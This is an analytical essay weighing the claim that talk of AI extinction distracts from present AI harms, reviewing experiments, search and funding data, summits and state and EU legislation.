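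The committee also had to take its 20 extra hours from another topic, perhaps farm subsidies. The Noema article raises a similar concern, that talk of AI extinction could draw attention away from climate change and pandemics. That would be crowding out, but it wouldn't explain why AI regulation is slow.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction talk makes individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms and did not find that it does. This doesn't settle whether such talk takes up committees' time.

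### Money and staff

Müller and Spielkamp argue that people worried about extinction also have more money. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of the effective altruism movement, has given $336 million to research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The foundation also pays for fellowships in government. In 2022 one of its fellows went to work for Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp call this a direct channel of influence.

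It does show access, but they don't report anything Heinrich did differently because of the fellow. As with the committee's hours, we have to ask how the money would otherwise have been used. A donor who gives to alignment research out of fear of extinction might have given nothing to research on hiring software. The better argument is that money affects whom lawmakers hear from, since a foundation that pays for staff in Congress has an advantage over a tenants' group that can't.

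Swoboda and colleagues summarise a blog post in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues that political leaders use talk of existential risk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with existing AI problems.

But Whittaker has named an obstacle unrelated to extinction talk. Asked whether Congress would act on AI, she replied that it had gone more than twenty years without passing a federal privacy bill, and she pointed to billions of dollars in lobbying by technology companies, according to the transcript in Nexa's *The Futurist Summit*. Most of those years came before anyone in Congress was discussing superintelligence, so whatever blocked a privacy law then could still be blocking one now.

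### Insiders as the only experts

On 9 September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Philip Ball, who describes the exchange in Prospect, thinks the industry has trained us to respond this way by spreading the idea that AI is the work of rare geniuses and too difficult for anyone else to understand. Bender told him that journalists believe people from the industry, whether they predict wonders or disasters, and label everyone else "sceptics". In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists similarly accuses technology leaders of monopolising the discussion.

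If only the people who build AI count as experts on it, officials may ask them which rules are workable, and they will tend to recommend rules their employers would accept. A specialist in employment law, who might know how to make companies liable for biased hiring software, may not be consulted.

Marcus points out that Coxon, having worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to what people there believe, but that this doesn't make him an authority on how the outside world works. Journalists could take Coxon's word on what insiders believe and look for other experts on the rest. However, deference to insiders can't fully explain why extinction gets attention. Hinton had left Google before he began warning the public, and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. Deference would also lend weight to the many industry leaders who say there is nothing to fear.

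### Do companies gain from talk of doom?

Critics say that talk of doom attracts money by making AI look powerful. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes Nature's editors, who wrote that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine" encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Marcus says that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone screams that AI will kill us all.

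Another Marcus essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, extends this argument to governments. He suggests exaggerated claims helped persuade the White House that the nation's survival depended on language models, and that this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned on Anthropic when it refused to let him use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. A government that wants a technology so badly is unlikely to restrict it. But Marcus only says "perhaps", and officials had other reasons to want AI, including competition with China.

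The other claim is that companies prefer rules about the future to liability now. Narayanan and his co-authors thought the regulations industry leaders proposed would "further cement their power". Michael Timothy Bennett pointed out in The Conversation that almost everything needed to build ChatGPT was in published research, so competitors could copy it, and that fearmongering gave established companies an opportunity. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is an oddly comfortable risk for a business, because profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody is left to care about them if it doesn't. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, said "Regulation today" is what really scares the companies.

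But most large technology companies don't warn of extinction. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has probably earned more from the AI boom than any other company, compared AI to a microwave oven. If talk of extinction were good for business, we'd expect them to join in. In 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he has since become more optimistic, as New Humanist notes, even as his company's value has risen to hundreds of billions of dollars. Coxon wrote that his warning was no "marketing stunt" and that, if anything, executives tone down their fears for the press.

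Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, even though it was the kind of regulation they supposedly want.

Critics can answer that Nadella and Huang run established businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic raise money on the promise of something far more powerful than today's products. They can also say that opposition to SB 1047 supports Kak's point, because companies don't mind discussing the future until a bill would bind them, as this one soon would have. Companies can benefit even from a fear they sincerely share and didn't invent. Marcus thinks at least some people in the companies believe what they say, but he still blames the warnings for enriching their employers.

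That last answer is the strongest, but accepting it means dropping the accusation that the companies are using fear as a trick. It leaves only the claim that warnings increase investment, and Marcus gives no figures for that. It is also too easy to be suspicious about who benefits. For example, when Bill Gates recently argued that elected officials, teachers and health workers should decide AI's future instead of the AI companies, *Science and Culture* responded that his plan would give Silicon Valley the powers of government.

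### Reforms that sound like science fiction

Mittelstadt and Wachter warned in 2023 about science fiction "dressed up as science". Besides taking up time, it could make the case for regulation sound silly. A senator who thinks AI laws are about killer robots may also dismiss a sensible bill on fraud. The Noema essay similarly warned that using such an emotive issue to draw attention to AI safety might backfire.

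Talking Points Memo describes conversations in which someone mentions extinction, someone else asks how a chatbot would make a deadly pathogen without laboratory staff, and they argue about that scenario instead of less extreme dangers. But the same article concludes that AI companies clearly need oversight. It compares the present arrangement to letting private firms compete, without safety rules, for a trillion-dollar prize to build the first nuclear weapon. Its author and Marcus are only two people, but they show that someone can find extinction talk a distraction and still want regulation.

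The claim that extinction talk invites ridicule is also hard to combine with the claim that it uses up limited attention. A senator would have to take extinction seriously to spend much of her time on it, but then it wouldn't discredit other reforms in her eyes. Both effects may still occur in the same legislature, among different people.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from its supporters' writings so that they could test it. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

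- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

A further premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. If the premises are true, it follows that the talk does distract. The paper therefore examines whether each effect happens, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

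Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm, which is convincing because investors could try the product for themselves. Their claim that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk is less convincing, because a richer company can also spend more on resisting regulation.

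They reply that executives have always dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did, so extinction talk isn't needed to explain why executives get meetings. It might still help explain why a broadcaster treats a departing AI researcher as an authority on the fate of humanity, as Bender complains.

They are least persuasive about whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive calling biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" as evidence that companies care about present harms. But a company can apologise for an embarrassing product and still talk to senators about superintelligence. They argue more persuasively that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may demand more of it.

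Their evidence about politicians is stronger. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems the same year he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians were still addressing present harms, but they can't show how much more those politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

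Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these effects would amount to distraction but concede that there could be some. For example, a person worried about present harms may want developers to remove bias from their training data, while a person worried about extinction may consider that a waste of effort. Once both sides accept that there is some distraction, they are arguing about how much, and the formal argument contains no quantities.

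As written, the argument needs all four effects, and critics haven't shown that extinction talk caused any of them. The Noema article's best point, that legislatures have limited time, appears only as an assumption behind the last premise. A critic could drop the claims about investment and executives and still argue that a parliament that spends the spring on superintelligence won't finish its hiring bill by summer.

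### Price's reply to Nature

Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accuses Nature's editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety, which he summarises as "big bang, low bar". The more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that we should want AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights. Anyone who tells the public to set extinction aside therefore has to be extraordinarily sure that AI won't cause it, and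 he thinks Nature's editors can't have had the expertise to be that sure.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would rule out almost anything, as long as someone could imagine it causing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. The Noema authors compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Price replies that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

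If those experts are even roughly right, Price has shown that governments shouldn't ignore the risk of extinction. But that doesn't answer the complaint that talking about it delays other laws. Nature's editors could accept his rule and still make that complaint. The Noema essay points out that an asteroid could wipe us out too, yet governments spend little on preventing it because other problems are more pressing. Price does say that regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk, and that limited time and money are a reason to tackle them together. That is sensible advice, but politicians may not follow it.

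### The claim that fear produces too much regulation

Some investors and officials complain about extinction talk because they think it leads to more regulation. According to *New Humanist*, Peter Thiel, an investor in OpenAI and Palantir, was among the first to warn that fear would cause harmful overregulation of AI. Müller and Spielkamp note that he thinks technology is stagnating and fears that a world government would hold it back further. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation.

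Thiel's prediction is the opposite of the distraction account's. If he is right, someone who wants AI regulated should talk about extinction more. Both predictions could come true only if they applied to different laws. For instance, frightened politicians might require safety tests for frontier models but never regulate biased hiring.

Spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023) linked that spring's doomsday warnings to a European "rush to regulate". But the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, so the warnings can't have started it. *New Humanist* gives more weight to the possibility that fear could lead democracies to act hastily and without proper debate. It notes that Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes without an act of Parliament or Congress. Yet those institutes could only make recommendations,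 so in this case fear didn't lead to overregulation.

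## Does hearing about extinction make people care less about present harms?

If doomsday warnings make misinformation and lost privacy look trivial, as the BMJ has complained, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Most of their comparisons showed no clear change in concern about present harms, one showed a clear rise, and another showed a fall. The title of their article does not reflect the fall.

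### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments online in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June, and nobody took part twice. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer researchers' questions, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

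Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, while the control group read nothing. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to human existence, another's were about harms already under way, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that no group's reading would be more sensational than another's.

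Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, a measure called capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this wording mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they used all three measures.

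The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
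| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so they had at least taken in the headlines. Of the seven changes in how people rated present harms, six were increases, though most were too small to distinguish from chance.

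### The one fall

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines really had no effect. Researchers usually take values below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of them were true, we would expect three or four to pass that test by luck. An adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests. The simplest method multiplies each p-value by that number, so a value of 0.01 among 20 tests becomes 0.20. Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment seems to be milder, but it still turns 0.03 into 0.37.

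After adjustment, the only change in the ratings of present harms with a p-value below 0.05 is a rise of 0.18 points in Study 1. This is some evidence against the distraction account, although the rise was on the capability question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 has an adjusted p-value of 0.051, which is too close to the cut-off to be a good reason for dismissing the result by itself. A stronger reason for doubt is that the same rating rose slightly in Study 3. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely among its participants. But those participants were all American, whereas half of those in Study 2 were British. British readers may have reacted differently, and the main article gives no separate figures for the two countries.

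The Study 2 results look like what critics of extinction talk would predict. People who had read about extinction rated present harms as slightly more likely but less significant, as someone might after comparing biased hiring software with human extinction. But the 0.42-point drop in rated significance is less than 5 percent of the scale's range, and a simple average of the two studies reduces the drop to about 0.15 points.

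Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" that extinction narratives systematically distract people, but their title goes further than their results by stating that such narratives "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* is less careful. It reports that Hoes checked the claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms and that the claim "simply is not true". It also objects to her phrase "sci-fi doom" and takes it as a sign that any bias she had ran against her finding. That is a reasonable argument for trusting her, but it doesn't make the experiments any broader.

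### Rating a harm and putting it first

A participant can rate both biased hiring and extinction nine out of ten, so she could decide that extinction should come first without changing her rating of biased hiring. This is a serious limitation because the distraction account is about priorities. A better test would ask people to rank the risks or divide a fixed budget between them.

Across their three studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including how people ranked the risks, how important they considered other social issues, whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they supported various AI policies. But in the main article they judge the distraction hypothesis only by capability, likelihood and impact, so the findings are about beliefs and don't show whether reading about extinction makes someone less willing to support a law on hiring software.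 Getting people to act is a separate problem, which message tests like those in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* address more directly.

In Study 3, participants considered existential harm less likely than present harms but rated the impact of both about the same. Taken literally, this means that human extinction would be roughly as significant as biased decisions or misinformation, which few people can believe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential disasters much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging if they happened. Participants in the Zurich experiments may have interpreted "significant" loosely, or rated present harms so high that the scale left little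 room to rate extinction higher. Either way, the impact question may be too imprecise to detect the effect that critics worry about most.

The likelihood question also covers only the next ten years, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2045 would correctly rate existential harm as unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, but the time limit may explain part of that gap.

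Finally, the comparison with a control group that read nothing shows the effect of adding extinction stories to someone's reading. Critics tend to imagine a newspaper running an extinction story in place of one about biased hiring. Testing that requires comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about present harms, which the article's text does not do. If stories about present harms make readers more concerned about them, replacing those stories would leave readers less concerned, even though the extinction stories themselves did not reduce concern.

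### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Before these experiments, the main evidence on the question was an analysis that Grunewald, who works in AI governance, wrote in late 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it heavily to reject the distraction argument. Grunewald was annoyed that people on both sides kept asserting their view without checking it, and he looked for signs of distraction in public data. He disclosed that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction.

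He first looked at Google searches for five prominent critics who work on present harms, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, along with five organisations and four topics such as algorithmic bias and copyright. After extinction became big news in spring 2023, searches for most of these rose or barely changed, but searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell.

A rise in searches proves little, because ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI increases searches about both extinction and topics such as algorithmic bias. After removing this common influence, he estimated whether extra interest in extinction went with more or less interest in each topic than expected. For most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

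Copyright was the clearest exception. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) in searches about extinction went with a decrease of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 0.44. That decrease would take a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 38th percentile. Searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly, by about 0.1, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for Bender rose by 0.4.

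Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations over the period, so the model implies that they would have risen more without the extinction news. But Grunewald pointed out that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, which makes this result hard to interpret.

He also admitted that the model was wrong in at least one respect. It assumes that only general interest in AI affects searches for both extinction and the other topic. But when a newspaper reports a warning of extinction and quotes Bender calling it nonsense, readers may look up both extinction and Bender. Her gain of 0.4 could come from such articles, in which case people were finding her through the extinction debate and might never have read what she wrote about present harms.

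The same doubt applies to his next piece of evidence. Critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before, and Bender, Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. This is good evidence that extinction talk did not make the critics invisible, but weaker evidence that anyone became more interested in biased hiring, since a critic can gain followers by disputing predictions of extinction.

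Several funders of work on present harms had not lost interest by late 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the money awarded in August may reflect decisions made before the extinction statement. Grunewald thought the figures ruled out only the worst and most immediate effects on funding.

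He was also unconvinced by a popular comparison with environmentalism, the claim that nobody complains that warnings about climate catastrophe distract from air pollution. He noted that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so such a complaint might be justified. Rich countries did clean up much of their air while worrying about the climate, but they might have done it faster without that worry.

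Overall, Grunewald found "some reason to think" that attention to extinction had not yet reduced attention to present harms, though he called each strand of evidence weak. Swoboda and colleagues go further, citing him for the idea that a focus on existential risk can amplify attention to other risks. A few of his estimates point that way, but most were indistinguishable from zero. The Swoboda paper has since come out as a peer-reviewed article, but that doesn't strengthen Grunewald's 2023 data.

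He eventually came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed on how likely AI was to cause extinction would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. That is probably true at the extremes, since everyone would give some parliamentary time to a 10 percent chance of universal death and none to a danger they were sure was imaginary. But two people who agreed on a 1 percent chance could still disagree about whether talking about it had delayed a bill on fraud.

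Nobody seems to have repeated his analysis with more recent searches or grants. A later study, *From Paperclips to Bombs*, traces how writers on LessWrong, a forum long associated with fears of superintelligence, discussed the risks of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the discussion shifted strongly towards tangible risks, and it shifted further after GPT-4. Most writers discussed the whole range of risks, so the shift didn't come from a split into rival camps. If thinking about extinction crowded out other concerns, we would expect to see it there first. However, the forum's members are unusual and choose what to write about, and tangible risks can include weapons made with AI's help, which aren't what most critics mean by present harms.

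There is less evidence about the press. Hoes and Gilardi, citing research on British news headlines, remark that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That research describes what newspapers printed, but it doesn't show what they would have printed in place of those stories.

### The visibility gap

The most developed academic version of the complaint is about governments' agendas. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks politicians discuss. They think that dramatic statements about extinction fuelled media coverage in 2023, and that the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among rich democracies, then took up the same story.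 They say both prioritised catastrophic risks and treated safety as a narrowly technical matter. People from marginalised communities, who suffer many of the documented harms, had little say.

To fill the gap, they reviewed the research on how large AI models affect people. They began with a few papers they already knew, followed citations to reach 64, and then searched five databases. After removing duplicates, they had 167 papers, published between January 2018 and October 2023. They sorted the harms into 14 types, which affect individuals, society or the natural world. Bias and discrimination came up especially often.

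This is solid evidence that researchers have documented many present harms. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count the topics on the agenda of the summit or the Hiroshima process, so their claim about what governments discussed rests on their reading of those events. (Grunewald agreed that the summit focused on existential risk, but thought this natural for a meeting about global dangers.) They also didn't compare governments' agendas before and after the extinction statement. Officials ignored plenty of research on algorithmic bias in 2019 too, when hardly any of them were talking about superintelligence, and the warnings in 2023 can't have caused a gap between research and government attention that already existed.

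Their 167 papers suggest that scientists kept studying present harms, but provide little evidence about distraction, since most of the research must have begun before extinction became front-page news. A count of papers from 2024 to 2026 would be more informative.

### From readers to institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI systems as human, discusses the visibility gap alongside the Zurich experiments and calls the question of distraction contested. It treats the experiments as evidence against the simple idea that individuals become distracted, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. This is the right way to read the two studies, because they could both be correct if voters still care about biased hiring as much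 as ever while every summit is about superintelligence.

Even for individuals, the experiments cover a short time. Participants read five headlines and answered questions about them. By February 2024, people in all four groups, including the control group, had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that year had dulled their concern about present harms, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many. The effect of several years of such headlines is still unknown, and measuring it would require questioning the same people repeatedly while recording what they read.

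The surveys also told people about present harms before asking for a rating, whereas in ordinary life somebody has to bring the subject up. If a newspaper's only AI reporter spends a month on a researcher's warning about extinction, she may not write about software that wrongly marks tenants as bad payers. Her readers would still be appalled by the software if a pollster described it to them, so their ratings wouldn't change, but they wouldn't know that it was being used in their own city. In the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi decided who read which headlines. That was the right way to isolate the effect on readers, but it left out editors' choices about what to cover, which are a large part of what critics complain about.

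Funders make similar choices. A foundation can respect work on hiring bias and still fund its next ten fellowships in extinction risk because its board finds the subject more urgent. A few years later, a ministry would have more extinction-risk specialists to hire. Grunewald's table of grants covers two foundations that already supported work on present harms, so this shift would not appear in it. The budgets of funders who were undecided in 2022 would be more useful.

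Legislators differ even more from the people in these studies. Advisers, lobbyists and party leaders affect what they work on, so a senator's private opinion of biased hiring may have little to do with whether a bill reaches the floor. Also, even if extinction headlines had made the public much less worried about discrimination, an agency with a legal duty to investigate it would still have had complaints to answer.

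## Did lawmakers neglect present harms while extinction was in the news?

Lawmakers kept making rules about present harms after extinction reached the front pages in 2023. In the American states, where several organisations have counted AI laws, legislatures passed dozens about present harms in 2025 for each one about catastrophe. This rules out the simplest version of the distraction argument, that extinction takes up all the time a legislature has for AI. It doesn't rule out that lawmakers would have passed more or stronger laws if they had heard less about extinction.

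Laws on AI rarely mention extinction. The closest term they usually use is "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack on a power grid could cause that much harm without threatening humanity. Treating every rule on catastrophic risk as a product of extinction talk therefore favors the claim that such talk distracted lawmakers, but no tracker separates rules about extinction from rules about smaller catastrophes.

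### What the main rules required

| | Duties that address present harms | Duties that address catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Agencies must write guidance on biased AI in housing, public benefits and federal contractors' hiring, on the treatment of workers, and on labelling synthetic media | Developers of the largest models must tell the government about their training runs and safety tests; agencies must set standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
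| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans on uses such as social scoring; checks on AI used in hiring, credit, schools and policing; labels on deepfakes; copyright policies and summaries of training data for general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, secure them and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (both 2025) | Almost none | Frontier developers must adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report critical safety incidents |

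Biden signed his order five months after the extinction statement, when the subject was still in the news, and it covered both kinds of risk. Joy Buolamwini had complained that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she welcomed the order as comprehensive. Other critics thought it would be hard to enforce, or that it paid too little attention to how companies gather data and build their systems, but they didn't say it ignored present harms.

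However, the order's main new duty on private companies was a reporting requirement for the largest models, while many of its provisions on present harms told agencies to write guidance. This probably had more to do with the president's powers than with his priorities. He could require the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. He had no similar power to write new rules for landlords' screening software, although civil rights law already applied to the landlords.

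Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended both the reporting requirements for frontier developers and the instructions to agencies on bias. The administration's dislike of both is a simpler explanation for the loss of the bias instructions than competition between the two.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act focused on how AI is used and listed risky applications such as hiring software. Lawmakers kept that list when they added rules on general-purpose models during later negotiations. The added rules also partly address present harms, since they cover copyright, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes damage to fundamental rights.

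The critics have a better argument about timing. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, as planned, while the duties on high-risk uses were due a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A job applicant in Madrid will therefore wait longer for protection from biased software than the Act promised, while the makers of the most powerful models already have to test them for systemic risks. But the Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the cost to business, not extinction. The amending law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so lawmakers were still addressing present harms.

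California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the clearest American laws on catastrophic risk. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they apply recognised standards to their frontier models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. Under the New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul later had changed, developers were to be open about training and deployment and to disclose safety plans and incidents, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

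California and New York passed laws on present harms as well as frontier laws, which suggests that the frontier laws did not use up their legislatures' willingness to regulate AI. In the session that produced SB 53, California also required companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, barred AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals, and restricted pricing algorithms. It also barred companies from defending themselves in court by claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously. That year, New York passed its own rules on AI companions and banned software that helps landlords coordinate rents.

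California's legislature also passed SB 7, a bill on employers' use of automated systems. According to Gluck and colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works with companies on data protection, the bill would have required employers to tell workers about such systems, limited which decisions the systems could make, and let affected workers see their data. Governor Newsom vetoed it, but legislators had worked on it in the same months as a bill about catastrophic risk.

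### Bletchley and Paris

The critics are right that the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, put less emphasis on present harms than on the dangers of frontier AI. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists four roundtables on risk. The first was about misuse of frontier models, including for biological and cyber attacks, the second about unpredictable leaps in capability, and the third about losing control of very advanced AI. Election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality were all covered in the fourth.

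The UK government chose to focus the summit on misuse and loss of control, as its introduction to the event said, and later reported that participants had found those two risks and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the event a "missed opportunity". They objected to the focus on speculative risks, but also to the exclusion of workers and the dominance of large technology companies, so a summit about biased hiring with the same guest list might have disappointed them nearly as much.

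The Bletchley summit's organisers said beforehand that they weren't belittling misinformation, bias or automation, which they thought other international talks and each country's own policies could handle better. Swoboda and colleagues agree, and compare Bletchley to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of habitat loss. That defence works only if someone else does deal with those other harms. Britain had just addressed some of them in the Online Safety Act, which became law six days before the summit and makes platforms responsible for illegal content and for protecting children. But Parliament had spent years on that act, and it wasn't written mainly for AI. Britain still has no general AI law that would cover hiring software or superintelligence.

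The Paris summit of February 2025 reversed the emphasis. Its organisers called it the AI Action Summit and chose themes such as AI in the public interest, the future of work, and innovation and culture. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. If talk of extinction had been the main obstacle to rules on present harms, those rules should have become easier to pass once governments stopped putting it first.

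It is difficult to find any rule on present harms that the summit's change of theme made possible. Over the next 18 months, the EU postponed its duties on high-risk uses and American states gave up on broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, while California and New York passed their laws on frontier AI. But this is weak evidence about the effect of the theme, because Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit and the politics of regulation changed with him.

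### Counting state bills

The American states provide the best numbers because Congress passed so little. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants federal law to override state AI laws, so a high count helps its case, but other counts are higher. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 bills and 144 laws. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues counted 159 laws in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, written for a research centre at New York University. The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of an "AI-related" bill; MultiState, for example, includes bills on task forces and self-driving cars.

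MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 laws by what they do:

- 67 deal with deepfakes.
- 28 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI, including the two frontier laws.
- 22 apply only to government's own use of AI.
- 27 contain no mandate at all.

The two frontier laws attracted most of the headlines but make up about 1.4 percent of the total. Deepfake bills passed fairly often. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, an earlier count, lists 301 introduced and 68 signed, or more than one in five, compared with 9 of 83 health care bills.

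Frontier models were also rare among bills that didn't pass. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers 210 of the year's bills, leaving out criminal laws and others unlikely to affect companies. Frontier and foundation models made up 2.9 percent of its classification and "AI safety" 5.4 percent. High-risk decisions, such as who gets a loan or a flat, made up 11.7 percent, employment 9.6 percent and health 8.8 percent. Some of the AI safety bills were probably about ordinary harms too, since the category includes any requirement for safety testing or protection for whistleblowers.

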